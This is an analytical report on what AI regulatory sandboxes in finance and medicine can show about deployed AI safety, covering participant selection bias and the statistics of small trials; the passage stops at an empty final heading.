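# What Regulatory Sandboxes Show About the Safety of Deployed AI

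## What a regulatory sandbox is and what a pilot can show

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited scheme in which a regulator supervises the trial of a new product, sometimes relaxing rules that would normally apply to it. Financial regulators used the idea first, for products such as payment apps and automated investment advice. Regulators of medicines, vehicles and personal data have since adopted it, and many of the products they supervise now contain artificial intelligence (AI). Companies admitted to a sandbox, known as participants, hope to reach the market sooner, while regulators hope to find out how a product behaves before large numbers of people depend on it.

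Experts disagree about whether a regulatory sandbox must, by definition, exempt participants from some rules. *Regulatory sandboxes in artificial intelligence*, a 2023 paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes participants as obtaining a waiver from specific legal provisions. The OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*, which reports on a webinar of November 2025, states that no definition is universally accepted. EU governments left exemptions optional when they agreed on common principles for sandboxes in December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The wider definition, which does not require exemptions, works better for questions of safety because a trial under the full rules can yield as much evidence as a trial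 under a waiver.

### From fintech to AI

The word "sandbox" comes from software development, where it means a closed environment in which programmers run untested code so that it cannot damage the rest of the system. In *Sandboxes for AI* (2025), the Datasphere Initiative, a think tank that keeps a worldwide list of regulatory sandboxes, traces the regulatory use of the word to this practice.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, formalized the idea in *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), a feasibility report to the Treasury. The report proposed a "safe space" in which businesses could try out products without immediately facing all the normal regulatory consequences. Applications opened in June 2016. The scheme ran two six-month test periods a year, gave each participant a case officer, and required a final report before the participant left. The FCA's *Regulatory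 sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) counted 146 applications to the first two rounds. The FCA accepted 50, and 41 of those firms began testing.

Regulators copied the scheme in other countries and adapted it for other sectors. The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs the AI Airlock for medical software. Its *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) announced a further sandbox for digital mental-health products that November. AI has also become more common in the original financial scheme. The FCA's *What we’re learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026) reports that 37% of the applications it covers involved AI, up from 31% in 2025.

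The Datasphere Initiative's *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026), which has the most recent worldwide count, lists 263 sandboxes in 93 countries. Ninety of them, in 39 countries, involve AI. The think tank classes 49 of the 90 as regulatory, 23 as operational (they offer data, software or computing power for tests) and 18 as a combination of the two.

Those figures are cumulative since 2015 and include schemes in which AI is only one technology among several, such as Japan's general sandbox. The earliest entry is a US Food and Drug Administration cloud-computing platform that does not call itself a sandbox. Most of the apparent growth since the think tank's previous count, which found 31 national AI sandboxes in January 2025, comes from a broader list. The total nearly tripled in a year and a half, but the newer list dates only 21 launches to 2025 and 2026. The accompanying map shows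 AI sandboxes in 14 EU member states, while The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* reported that in May 2026 only one of the 27 had an operating sandbox of the kind the EU's AI Act requires.

### Four forms of sandbox

Sandbox trials can be grouped into four forms by what the AI system did during the trial and whom its outputs reached. This grouping is more useful for judging what evidence a scheme can produce than the scheme's official category, which gives little idea of it.

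Some sandboxes offer legal advice but no testing. A company describes its product, and officials explain which rules apply and how to meet them. According to the OECD, Spain's pilot worked largely this way, turning the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into practical compliance steps.

Others test the system on stored or synthetic data, so the test doesn't affect anyone's treatment, loan or journey. The FCA proposed a "virtual sandbox" of this type in 2015, in which firms would try out products on public data sets or on data from other firms.

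In a shadow test, the AI runs on real cases as they arrive, but its outputs do not affect what anyone does. A hospital might run a scan-reading tool on every chest X-ray it takes in a month while its radiologists write their reports without seeing the tool's findings. The hospital would then compare the tool's findings with the reports.

In a live test, the outputs affect real people. The FCA's scheme for this is called AI Live Testing. The FCA (2026) said its second group of firms began testing in April. Retail Banker International (2026) reported that the group included Barclays, Lloyds and UBS, and that the trials would involve real customers.

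Some trials combine more than one form of test. The early FCA sandbox included several tests of robo-advice, which is financial advice that an algorithm generates. In one, customers received the algorithm's report immediately but were told not to act on it until a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable. Customers saw real output, as in a live test, but a qualified adviser checked it before the second message went out.

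A live test may also run under regulatory relief, as Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals does. In 2015 the FCA listed the main tools it could use: waiving certain rules, writing a letter promising no enforcement action over the agreed tests, or giving an unlicensed start-up a restricted authorisation for the trial only. The letter bound only the regulator, so participants stayed liable to their customers. Such relief changes a participant's legal risk but does not by itself make the trial's measurements better or worse.

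### Three questions a pilot may answer

A pilot can address whether the rules fit the product, whether the system performed acceptably in the trial, and whether it will be safe in wide use. A good answer to one of these questions does not settle the next, though participants and regulators sometimes assume it does.

Whether the rules fit a product is a legal question, and officials can often settle it without testing the product. In *Regulatory Sandboxes*, the law professor Hilary Allen (2025) cites a 2019 report by a UN office and a Cambridge research centre, which found that regulators could resolve most questions arising from sandbox tests without live testing. The answer is useful to a company but doesn't show how often its product goes wrong. A lender may learn that it must keep records of its credit-scoring model and explain every refusal. It could comply fully while the model still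 rejects people who would have repaid.

Judging performance requires counting failures, but the count means little without the exposure, meaning the number of cases, users, miles or actions in which a failure could have occurred. "No serious errors" is weak evidence after 40 cases and much stronger evidence after 40,000. Sandboxes tend to cover few cases by design. The FCA limited each restricted authorisation to the volumes in the firm's testing plan so that a faulty product could harm only a few people, which also limited the number of cases anyone could learn from.

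The count also needs a comparator, something to measure the result against. It might be the service people use today, a human professional doing the same task, or a group of similar people who go without the product. An error rate of 2% is alarming if human staff make one mistake in a thousand, but welcome if they make one in twenty. In one example from the FCA's first-year review, customers who used a savings tool saved at a significantly higher rate than a control group of comparable customers. The regulator had suggested a human comparator for robo-advice as early as 2015, with advisers reviewing the algorithm's recommendations before any transaction.

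When nobody can quickly establish the right answer, testers often report a concordance rate, the share of cases in which a human reviewer agrees with the AI's decision. Collecting it takes little extra work because the reviewer is usually already there as a safeguard, but it is easy to mistake for accuracy. The reviewer and the system may make the same mistake, and a reviewer who sees the system's answer first may approve it without much thought. A rate of 98% also doesn't show whether the other 2% were minor disagreements over wording or errors that would have hurt someone.

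Even a trial with plenty of cases, a sensible comparator and few failures shows only how the system performed with those users, those tasks and that much supervision. Results in wider use may differ because the trial's participants, users or tasks were not typical, which is called a selection effect. Some selection effects come from the trial's safeguards. The FCA, for example, considered among other protections a rule based on clinical trials that would allow testing only on customers who had given informed consent. This is fair to customers, but people who volunteer for an experimental financial product may well be more confident with money or technology than those who are later given it by default.

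The tasks tested can also be untypical. The OECD describes a pilot in Singapore in which 17 organisations that deploy AI worked with 16 specialist testing firms. One of the chatbots handled English queries safely but leaked confidential information when testers wrote to it in Mandarin, so testing only in English would not have revealed the problem.

The effect of supervision is harder to allow for. In most of the FCA's robo-advice tests, qualified advisers checked the algorithm's output, so good outcomes for those customers came from the algorithm and the adviser together. If a firm later sells the service without the adviser, the trial tested a different product. A record of the advisers' corrections would be more useful than the customers' outcomes, because it would show how often the algorithm would have erred on its own.

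For these reasons, only evidence from wide use can fully show how safe a product is in wide use. Post-market surveillance, the monitoring of a product's safety after it is in general use, collects that evidence. It can catch failures too rare to appear in a small trial, and problems that arise with a software update or a new kind of user. A sandbox can prepare for it by establishing what to monitor and what failure rate to expect. But many sandbox products may never reach wide use. According to the Datasphere Initiative, solutions developed in sandboxes often struggle to move into real-world deployment. If a product is never widely used, there is no wider record against which to check the trial.

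### The case for sandboxes and the main doubt

The law professor Wolf-Georg Ringe made the case for AI sandboxes in a 2023 essay that Allen quotes at length. Ringe argued that AI legislation is slow to pass and hard to revise, while a regulator can adjust a sandbox quickly as the technology changes. Trials in a controlled setting also let the regulator find and reduce risks to consumers. When officials and developers work on a real product together, the rules that follow should be better informed. The OECD adds that regulators can refine a requirement before they apply it at scale.

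Some evidence supports the claim about better rules. In December 2025, Spain's AI supervision agency published compliance guides that drew on its pilot. The claim about consumer protection is harder to check because it depends on whether regulators detect failures during the trial and whether outsiders can see how many there were.

The main doubt about regulatory sandboxes is what Brown and Piroska (2022), in *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance*, call "riskwashing". They argue that the fintech sandbox is supposed to control the risks of new products, but its design makes those products look safer without containing the risks. Passing through a supervised scheme becomes a kind of endorsement, regardless of what the trial measured.

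Allen reaches a similar conclusion from empirical studies of fintech sandboxes, which mostly examine whether participants attract funding, obtain patents and survive as businesses. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that firms in the UK sandbox raised more capital, but could not rule out that investors were simply treating admission as an endorsement. Allen points out that none of this shows a benefit to anyone except the firms. Allen also argues that what regulators learn is "skewed from the start" because companies choose whether to apply and officials choose among them, and that a regulator that has picked and nurtured a firm may become its cheerleader.

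In its fact sheet *Regulatory Sandboxes in Financial Services, Fintech, and AI* (Skerry, 2026), the consumer group Public Citizen relies on Allen's article to oppose all AI sandboxes. The evidence doesn't support going that far. Missing data on public benefit is a reason to collect the data, and Allen objects mainly to schemes that suspend legal protections. That objection applies much less to a shadow test or a test on synthetic data, in which no one gives up any protection. Allen also doubts that generative AI is very useful, based on evidence from 2024 that is out of date now that there are newer systems, but the argument about what regulators can learn doesn't depend on that.

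The FCA's review of the sandbox's first year gives the doubt some support. Among its indicators of success, the FCA reported that 75% of the first group of firms had completed testing, around 90% of those were heading for a wider launch, and at least 40% had received investment during or after their tests. On consumer protection, it reported that every test had kept to the standard safeguards and that one firm had used its exit plan because too few customers had signed up. The review gives no figure for how often the robo-advice was unsuitable, although a qualified adviser checked it in most of those tests.

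## Who gets into a sandbox and how that affects the results

Selection can affect a sandbox's results at several points. Firms decide whether to apply, the regulator chooses among them, and some drop out before the end. The trial plan then limits the tasks the system may attempt, and users may have to volunteer or pass eligibility checks. These steps usually select for firms, tasks and users with fewer failures, though some factors have the opposite effect.

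### Which firms apply

Small companies send most of the applications to the AI Airlock, the sandbox run by the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA. According to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), 30 of the 39 applicants whose size it recorded had 50 staff or fewer, and only two had more than 250. The MHRA suggests that large companies and universities may have needed longer for internal approval than the two-week application window allowed. In the second round, micro and small enterprises sent 76% of the applications (*AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report*, 2026). About 68% of the products were operational prototypes or at a pre-clinical stage, and only 14% were already on the market.

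A sample full of prototypes could make AI look less safe than it is in the market, since developers usually fix some faults before they sell anything. The applicants' motives probably bias the sample the other way, because a developer that neglects safety has little reason to invite a regulator to watch. Evaluators from the University of Nottingham, whom the MHRA commissioned to study the pilot independently, interviewed every participating organisation twice and found that many were strongly committed to safety and wanted to understand the rules better.

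Legal incentives also affect which companies take part. The EU's AI Act requires sandboxes, but companies don't have to join them, and the law professor Deirdre Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, gives several reasons why they may stay away. They may worry about confidentiality, they cannot expect relief from the rules, and completing the sandbox does not earn them a legal presumption that their product complies. The Datasphere Initiative adds intellectual property and liability to the list of deterrents. Under the Act, authorities must offer "broad and equal access", with priority for small firms and start-ups, but they cannot make companies apply. Those that stay away will include some with problems to hide and some with safe products and valuable trade secrets, so their absence doesn't bias the results in one clear direction.

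### Which firms the regulator admits

Regulators turn away most applicants. According to the MHRA's phase 2 report, the Airlock received 51 applications in that round and admitted seven. Only three of the seven tested a product on data, while the other four took part in expert workshops about theirs.

Spain's digital ministry published totals for the country's AI sandbox in *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The FCA gave the number of applications to the first round of AI Live Testing in *FOI2025/00962* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, and the number to its general sandbox in a second reply, *FOI2026/00771* (2026). Its metrics page, *Theme 4*, covers the Supercharged Sandbox, which gives firms data and computing power for testing AI.

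| Scheme | Applications | Admitted | Share admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Airlock pilot, 2024–25 | about 40 | 5 | 13% |
| AI Airlock phase 2, 2025–26 | 51 | 7 | 14% |
| Spain's AI sandbox, 2025–26 | 44 | 12 | 27% |
| FCA AI Live Testing, first group, 2025 | 52 | 7 | 13% |
| FCA Supercharged Sandbox, first group | 132 | 23 | 17% |
| FCA Regulatory Sandbox (all technologies), 2025/26 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

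Even these basic counts are uncertain. The Datasphere Initiative's case study *MHRA* (2026) reports 36 applications and four acceptances for the Airlock pilot, which apparently leaves out a fifth firm that was admitted and later became insolvent. The FCA's 2026 reply gives 55 acceptances for the first two rounds of its sandbox, while its 2017 review gave 50.

The FCA's general sandbox has also become much harder to enter, accepting 16 of 52 applicants in 2024/25 and 14 of 142 a year later. More competition for roughly the same number of places probably changes who gets in, so fewer failures in the second year would not prove that products had improved.

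The FCA planned to admit about five to ten firms to each AI Live Testing group, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2025). It named seven firms in the first group, including NatWest, Santander and Monzo, and eight in the second, for which it gave no application count. Only three of the 52 first-round applications were in the two banking categories, but banks took three of the seven places. Either every applicant in those categories got in, or some banks applied under another category, which is possible because firms classified themselves and the FCA did not check. Either way, the first group contains more big, heavily supervised companies than one would expect from the applications, 17 of which were in compliance technology, the largest category.

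The Airlock selection criterion that matters most for safety evidence is what its evaluators call "Airlock readiness". The MHRA required that a product could benefit patients, was innovative, posed a regulatory challenge and was ready for trial. Applicants that wanted to test on data also needed their own data and test environment, and reviewers considered how much staff time and money each applicant could commit. The MHRA looked for readiness because the pilot had only a few months for testing. The evaluators thought the selection process was fair, but they would have welcomed more ambitious projects and noted that the chosen candidates were "already well developed in their thinking".

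Readiness in this sense describes the company more than the product. Several pilot products were so early in development that they had no technical files yet. But a company with clinical data, a working test environment and people to run it has had the chance to find many of its own errors before the regulator arrives. It is likely to have a lower failure rate than a competitor without those resources, and the competitor may eventually sell its product too.

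Other regulators select firms in much the same way. The FCA describes AI Live Testing as a service for firms that are ready to use AI, and its general sandbox prioritises firms that can apply for authorisation within three months. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) proposes admission criteria for sandboxes run by EU authorities, including readiness for controlled testing and adequate resources.

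Selecting for novelty is the main factor that could make sandbox results less favourable, because unfamiliar products may well fail more often than established ones. Of the applicants the FCA rejected, 58% were turned down at least partly because their product was not a "genuine innovation", and the MHRA wanted products that existing rules fit badly. Nobody has measured whether this outweighs the effect of choosing capable companies, so it is reasonable to expect that sandbox results are too favourable, but this has not yet been shown for these schemes.

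### Dropouts, permitted tasks and willing users

Few participants have left the AI schemes early. Four of the five in the Airlock pilot finished, as did 11 of the 12 in Spain's scheme, and all seven in the Airlock's second phase produced case studies. But in groups this small, one departure can change the average a lot. Suppose 11 finishers each have an error rate of 1% and the firm that left had a rate of 13%. The average is 1% for finishers but 2% for everyone admitted. A firm that leaves because its product is failing therefore makes the published results look better. The participant that left the Airlock pilot did so because of insolvency, which is little evidence of how well its software worked.

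Restricting the tasks an AI may do usually lowers the measured rate of serious harm. Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, for instance, covers only drugs on an approved list. A tight schedule can also narrow the tasks. Three of the four participants that finished the Airlock pilot had also wanted to explore whether their product counted as a medical device, but the MHRA dropped that question for lack of time and resources. Participants told the evaluators that the schedule limited the work to the feasible parts of each problem.

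Finally, the results depend on which users volunteer. *Paternalism, Autonomy, or Both?* (2021), a study of energy-saving programmes, surveyed 2,070 randomly chosen customers who had not joined its experiment and compared them with the volunteers in its control group. The volunteers used about 17% more electricity in July, had higher incomes and were more interested in saving energy. They were both willing and able to cut their use, so the programme would probably achieve less among customers in general.

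Confident volunteers may make an AI product look safer by noticing wrong answers that other people would act on. They may also try unusual uses and uncover more faults. Professional testers may be unrepresentative too. The clinicians who tried one Airlock product, a tool for searching medical guidelines, were disproportionately trainees, and the MHRA warned that experienced doctors might trust or question its output differently. A shadow test avoids much of this problem because it can run on every case that arrives, including those where nobody would have volunteered to rely on the result.

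### How selection changes an average

In a hypothetical example, half of all developers are careful and make serious errors in 1% of cases, while the other half are careless and make them in 5%. If a sandbox admits nine careful developers for every careless one, and each developer handles the same number of cases, the serious error rate is 1.4% in the sandbox, compared with 3% among all developers.

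- Market average: (0.5 × 1%) + (0.5 × 5%) = 3%
- Sandbox average: (0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 5%) = 1.4%

The sandbox's error rate of 1.4% is less than half the market rate of 3%, even though every error in the sandbox was counted correctly. A regulator relying on the sandbox rate would expect 1,400 serious errors in 100,000 cases on the market, but would see 3,000. A longer trial with the same firms would only measure the 1.4% more precisely. If the one careless developer dropped out, the average would fall to 1%. The bias can also run the other way. A scheme that valued novelty so highly that it admitted nine careless firms for each careful one would report a rate of 4.6%.

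A regulator that knew which developers were careless, and how common they were in the market, could correct the figure by weighting each group accordingly. In practice it has to guess from visible characteristics such as size, sector and experience. The standard study of whether such corrections work, Allcott's *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015), comes from energy policy. It examined a programme run by the US company Opower, in which electricity utilities mailed households a comparison of their energy use with their neighbours'. Site selection bias occurs when the places that try a programme first are not typical of those that follow.

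Opower's programme suited the question unusually well. Utilities had run it as 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households, and had sent almost the same letter in each. Only about 0.6% of households opted out in the first year, so opt-outs hardly affected the sample. Allcott used detailed data on 508,000 households from the first ten trials to predict the average saving in the next 101, adjusting in two ways for differences between the households.

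The later trials cut electricity use by 1.26% on average. The two predictions were too high by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points, or roughly a third and a half of the true effect. Adjusting for electric heating increased the error. Homes with electric heating saved more, and the later sites had more of them, so the adjustment raised the forecast even though the actual savings were lower.

Who went first explained much of the decline. Early utilities tended to serve richer and more environmentally minded areas, where people responded more strongly to the letters. Many utilities also started with their heaviest users, who had the most to save, and then expanded to others. On average, each further trial at the same utility did 0.09 points worse than the one before. Observable features of the utilities explained just under a third of the decline between earlier and later sites, so an analyst could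 not have corrected most of the bias with the data available.

Allcott measured the benefits of a letter, so the size of the gap can't be used to estimate AI error rates. A medical case that Allcott recounts is closer to a sandbox. In the 1990s, two large trials of surgery to clear the carotid artery in the neck accepted only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates. The results were good, and use of the operation nearly doubled. Researchers then found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, where some patients might have done better with drugs. Because those trials also had a readiness criterion, their results didn't show how much the outcome depended on the surgeon.

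Allcott found that US hospitals that had hosted clinical trials had lower death rates from heart attacks and pneumonia than those that had not, but more hospital-acquired conditions. A regulator would therefore need to check the direction of the bias separately for each kind of failure.

### Choosing strong candidates on purpose

Regulators can fairly answer much of this criticism by saying that a sandbox meant to improve the rules may choose the participants who can teach officials most in the time available. The MHRA takes this position. It says the Airlock was meant to identify regulatory challenges, not to assess whether products conformed to the law, and its staff did not inspect the test data. In the six months that a struggling company might spend trying to get access to a hospital's records, a capable one can design a test that exposes a gap in the guidance. It can also be rational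 to begin where success is likely, as Allcott says of the utilities.

The reply justifies the selection as long as nobody then uses the results as evidence about the market, but such use is hard to prevent. Airlock participants told the evaluators that taking part had raised their public profile and increased their legitimacy. At the closing event of Spain's sandbox, the secretary of state for AI, María González Veracruz, said the project had shown that AI can be developed and deployed in safe and trustworthy environments. The ministry describes a programme of training, advice and help with compliance, and its announcement gives no failure rates.

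Selection bias can also affect the rules that regulators base on sandbox results. A documentation requirement that works for a company with its own test environment may be too much for a firm of five people, or may miss the mistakes that such a firm tends to make. Regulators who want to use a sandbox to write rules for everyone therefore have reason to admit some weaker candidates.

### Remedies

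The easiest improvement is to publish the rejected and withdrawn cases, and Spain has already published its rejections. The ministry's *Resolución de la Secretaria de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial* (2025) lists 12 admitted and 29 rejected systems, with the reasons for each refusal and, where officials scored the application, its score. Nine of the 29, for example, failed because officials did not consider them high-risk AI systems or could not tell from the application whether they were. The two lists total 41, but the ministry later counted 44 applications, and three file numbers are missing without explanation.

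By contrast, the FCA publishes the names of accepted sandbox firms once they begin testing. For other applicants, it gives totals and common reasons for refusal. *Innovation Insights* reports that 87% of applicants to the sandbox and the FCA's advice service were start-ups with fewer than ten employees. Naming rejected firms could deter companies that already worry about confidentiality, but a matching profile of admitted firms would let readers compare them with applicants without identifying those rejected. Such comparisons can reveal a selection effect, but Allcott's failed adjustments show that they can't be relied on to remove it.

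A regulator could go further by setting minimum standards and then drawing lots among the applicants who met them. Spain could have done this with the applications it had. Instead, it admitted the two highest scorers in each sector, plus one extra medical system for variety. It rejected eight systems with no recorded fault except that others in their sector scored higher. Five of these were medical products, including a patient-history search tool that scored 67.5. A job-matching system got in with 54.0 because its sector had less competition.

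A lottery cannot correct for firms that never apply, and it works poorly with very few places. In the invented market above, random draws of five developers would have an average error rate of 3% over many repetitions. But about 19% of draws would contain at least four careful firms, and so show an error rate of 1.8% or less. *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (2024) similarly found that, in simulations of migration experiments with only a handful of sites, random choice was sometimes little better than picking the sites with the highest predicted effects. For groups the size of the Airlock's, it makes more sense to divide applicants by the features most likely to affect safety and draw at random within each division.

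The third remedy is to seek out hard settings. Allcott recommends extra effort to recruit reluctant partners, much as survey researchers follow up with people who don't respond at first. For a medical sandbox, these partners might be hospitals with old computer systems, few specialists or many patients who speak little English. The regulator could also lower the readiness barrier by supplying what weaker applicants lack. The FCA's Supercharged Sandbox provides data and computing power, and the MHRA plans to explore better test environments in the Airlock's third phase, which is funded for three years from April 2026.

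A sandbox that overrepresents hard settings will overstate the system's average error rate, so it needs to report results from those settings separately. Suppose a system errs in 2% of cases at well-equipped hospitals and 6% at poorly equipped ones, and the sandbox tests equal numbers of each. The raw average is 4%. If only a fifth of the system's eventual cases will come from poorly equipped hospitals, the better estimate for general use is 2.8%. A poorly equipped hospital deciding whether to buy the system should still look at the 6%.

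## How much a small supervised trial can prove

Even a sandbox with perfectly typical participants would usually test too few cases to rule out rare failures.

### The rule of three

Suppose an AI system fails in a proportion p of cases, and each case is independent of the others. The chance that one case goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n cases in a row go well is (1 − p)^n. After a trial with no failures, the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

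(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works well for samples of more than about 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. Drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that did not appear in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The same calculation works for cars, using miles instead of cases.

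The table below applies the rule to three trial sizes from real sandboxes and one much larger trial. Two of the sizes, 250 and 1,250, come from Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives 250 as the number of patients in the pilot's first phase of physician review. The third size, 436, comes from a product in the UK's AI Airlock. The table assumes that each trial had no failures, though the real ones may have had some.

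| Clean cases | 95% upper bound | Failures per million uses at that rate | Chance that a system failing once in 1,000 uses gets a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 12,000 | 78% |
| 436 | 0.7% | 6,900 | 65% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 2,400 | 29% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | practically zero |

A trial of 250 cases with no failures is therefore compatible with a worst case of 12,000 failures in a million uses. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson suggest 2/(5n) as a best single estimate, which for 250 cases gives 0.16%, or 1,600 failures per million. A regulator that wants to know whether a trial has ruled out an unacceptable risk still needs the worst-case figure, which is the upper bound.

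It makes more sense to choose the unacceptable failure rate first and then calculate the sample size needed to rule it out. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 cases without a failure, 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995, and 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. A single failure raises these numbers considerably. One failure in 250 cases puts the upper bound at about 1.9%, and bringing it back down to 1.2% would take about 400 cases in total. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing AI control systems, points out that the required sample grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the permitted limit.

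The rule also applies to subgroups. If only 30 of the 250 patients are over 80, a trial with no failures is still consistent with a failure rate of about 10% in that age group.

A small sample can easily miss rare unsafe outputs. One example is AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes for mistakes at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study that OpenAI funded and co-wrote, describes an audit of 100 cases from an early version. Penda's quality team could rate 99 of the outputs and found none of them harmful. In a later randomised trial of a newer version, described in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues), experts reviewed 1,000 outputs that had triggered the tool's most serious alert. They judged 11 unsafe and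 inappropriate, and another 31 somewhat so. The versions, cases and reviewers all differed, so the later figures don't show that the audit was wrong. But if 1.1% of a tool's outputs were unsafe, a 99-case audit would find none of them about a third of the time.

### What weakens the bound

All these figures assume independent cases. Ten renewals for one patient, or a hundred scans from one machine, provide less information than the same number from different patients or machines, because one quirk of that patient or machine can affect every case. The usual correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of cases per patient or site and ρ measures how alike those cases are. With ten cases per patient and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 250 cases count as about 130 and the upper bound rises to 2.3%. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation and recommends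 modelling the dependence directly.

The problem is worse for failures that depend entirely on the site. If an AI system always fails with a certain type of hospital record system, 1,000 cases without a failure at ten hospitals count as only ten observations. Up to 26% of hospitals could still have that type of record system.

A count of zero failures also depends on how thoroughly researchers looked for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "no adverse events" claim to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients researchers studied and for how long. If a trial detects only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles, to 2.4% for 250 cases with no detected failures. In Korom and colleagues' study, Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit but got answers from fewer than 39% of them. Agweyu and colleagues lost touch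 with fewer than 1% of their patients, but their 14-day follow-up could not detect harm that took a month to appear.

Companies can also get a clean result by choosing when to stop testing. Suppose a system fails in 1% of cases and its developer keeps testing until it has 250 clean cases in a row. This will take about 1,130 cases on average, including about 11 failures. If the developer reports only the final 250, the upper bound on the failure rate appears to be 1.2%, and the same method would eventually give the same bound for a system that failed in 5% of cases. Kaur recommends publishing the sampling plan and decision criteria in advance. The plan need not fix the number of cases. *CORE-RL*, for instance, proposes extending a test only while a pass still looks feasible. This saves effort, but the developer then has to adjust the bound to account for the repeated checks.

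Software updates cause a similar problem. During the first month of the AI Consult rollout, Penda changed the alert thresholds, the instructions to the model and the code that called it. Korom and colleagues sensibly based their main analysis on the period after that. If a sandbox participant updates its system after 150 of 250 cases, only the last 100 are direct evidence about the current version, and they put the upper bound on its failure rate at 3%. The earlier cases still count if the developer can show that the update did not affect the failures in question, but that is hard to show when the language model itself has changed.

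### Comparators and their cost

In a medical trial, some patients will get worse even if the AI does nothing wrong. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a safety study of an inhaled painkiller, was planned for 1,250 patients. If none of them had developed liver problems, the upper bound on the rate would have been 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected 16 such problems in that population even without the drug, so they added a control group of similar size and a larger group from another period.

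In the Kenyan trial, 14 patients whose clinicians used AI Consult died or went into hospital, compared with 17 in the control group. An independent review linked none of these events to the tool. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher.

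That trial analysed more than 9,300 patients but could not settle whether the tool helped. One of its authors, Bilal Mateen, said that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, according to NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. Comparing two rates takes many more cases than setting an upper limit on one. Kaur calculates that a trial needs about 4,670 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. A sandbox trial of a few hundred cases is therefore unlikely to show that an AI is safer than the people it would replace, unless those people make mistakes very often. Existing records can provide a cheaper comparison, as long as the earlier cases were similar and staff recorded failures in the same way.

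### Agreement with a reviewer

A concordance rate depends on the reviewer as well as on the AI. In Korom and colleagues' study, two physicians independently rated 1,387 visits, after training and with worked examples to guide them. They often disagreed about whether the clinician had made a significant error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

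The following invented example has a similar level of disagreement. An AI approves 100 prescription renewals, and two physicians review all of them separately.

| | Physician B accepts | Physician B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician A accepts** | 83 | 7 |
| **Physician A rejects** | 7 | 3 |

Each physician accepts 90 of the 100 renewals, so the concordance rate is 90% whichever one reviews them. A program that approved all 100 requests without reading them would have the same rate. The physicians agree with each other on only 86 renewals, and they both reject the same renewal three times. The AI may have made between three and 17 mistakes, depending on who was right in the disputed cases, or more if both physicians missed something.

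In a letter to Utah's medical licensing board, the American College of Physicians (2026) argued that rates of agreement between physicians and the AI do not by themselves show that a tool is safe. It asked for evidence on whether the AI misses clinically significant problems, wrongly approves or refuses renewals, or works worse for underserved groups. Reviewers may also depend on the AI for their facts. Utah's physicians judged renewals on information the AI had gathered, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. If the AI never asks about a new symptom, it and the physician may both wrongly approve the renewal because neither knows about the symptom.

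The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that measured how far reviewers follow an AI's answer when they see it first. Twenty-seven radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The suggestions were wrong unusually often, so the figures may not carry over to ordinary practice, but a concordance rate collected this way would have counted many shared mistakes as successes.

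A judge who agrees with an algorithm more often doesn't necessarily make better decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of an algorithm that advises on bail in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge's decisions matched its recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge did not see it and about 76% when the judge did. The rate of wrong decisions did not change. The algorithm alone tended to do worse than the judge.

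A concordance rate is more useful if reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer, and if the trial also reports how often the reviewers agree with one another. A separate panel can judge how serious the disagreements were.

### The harm that review prevents

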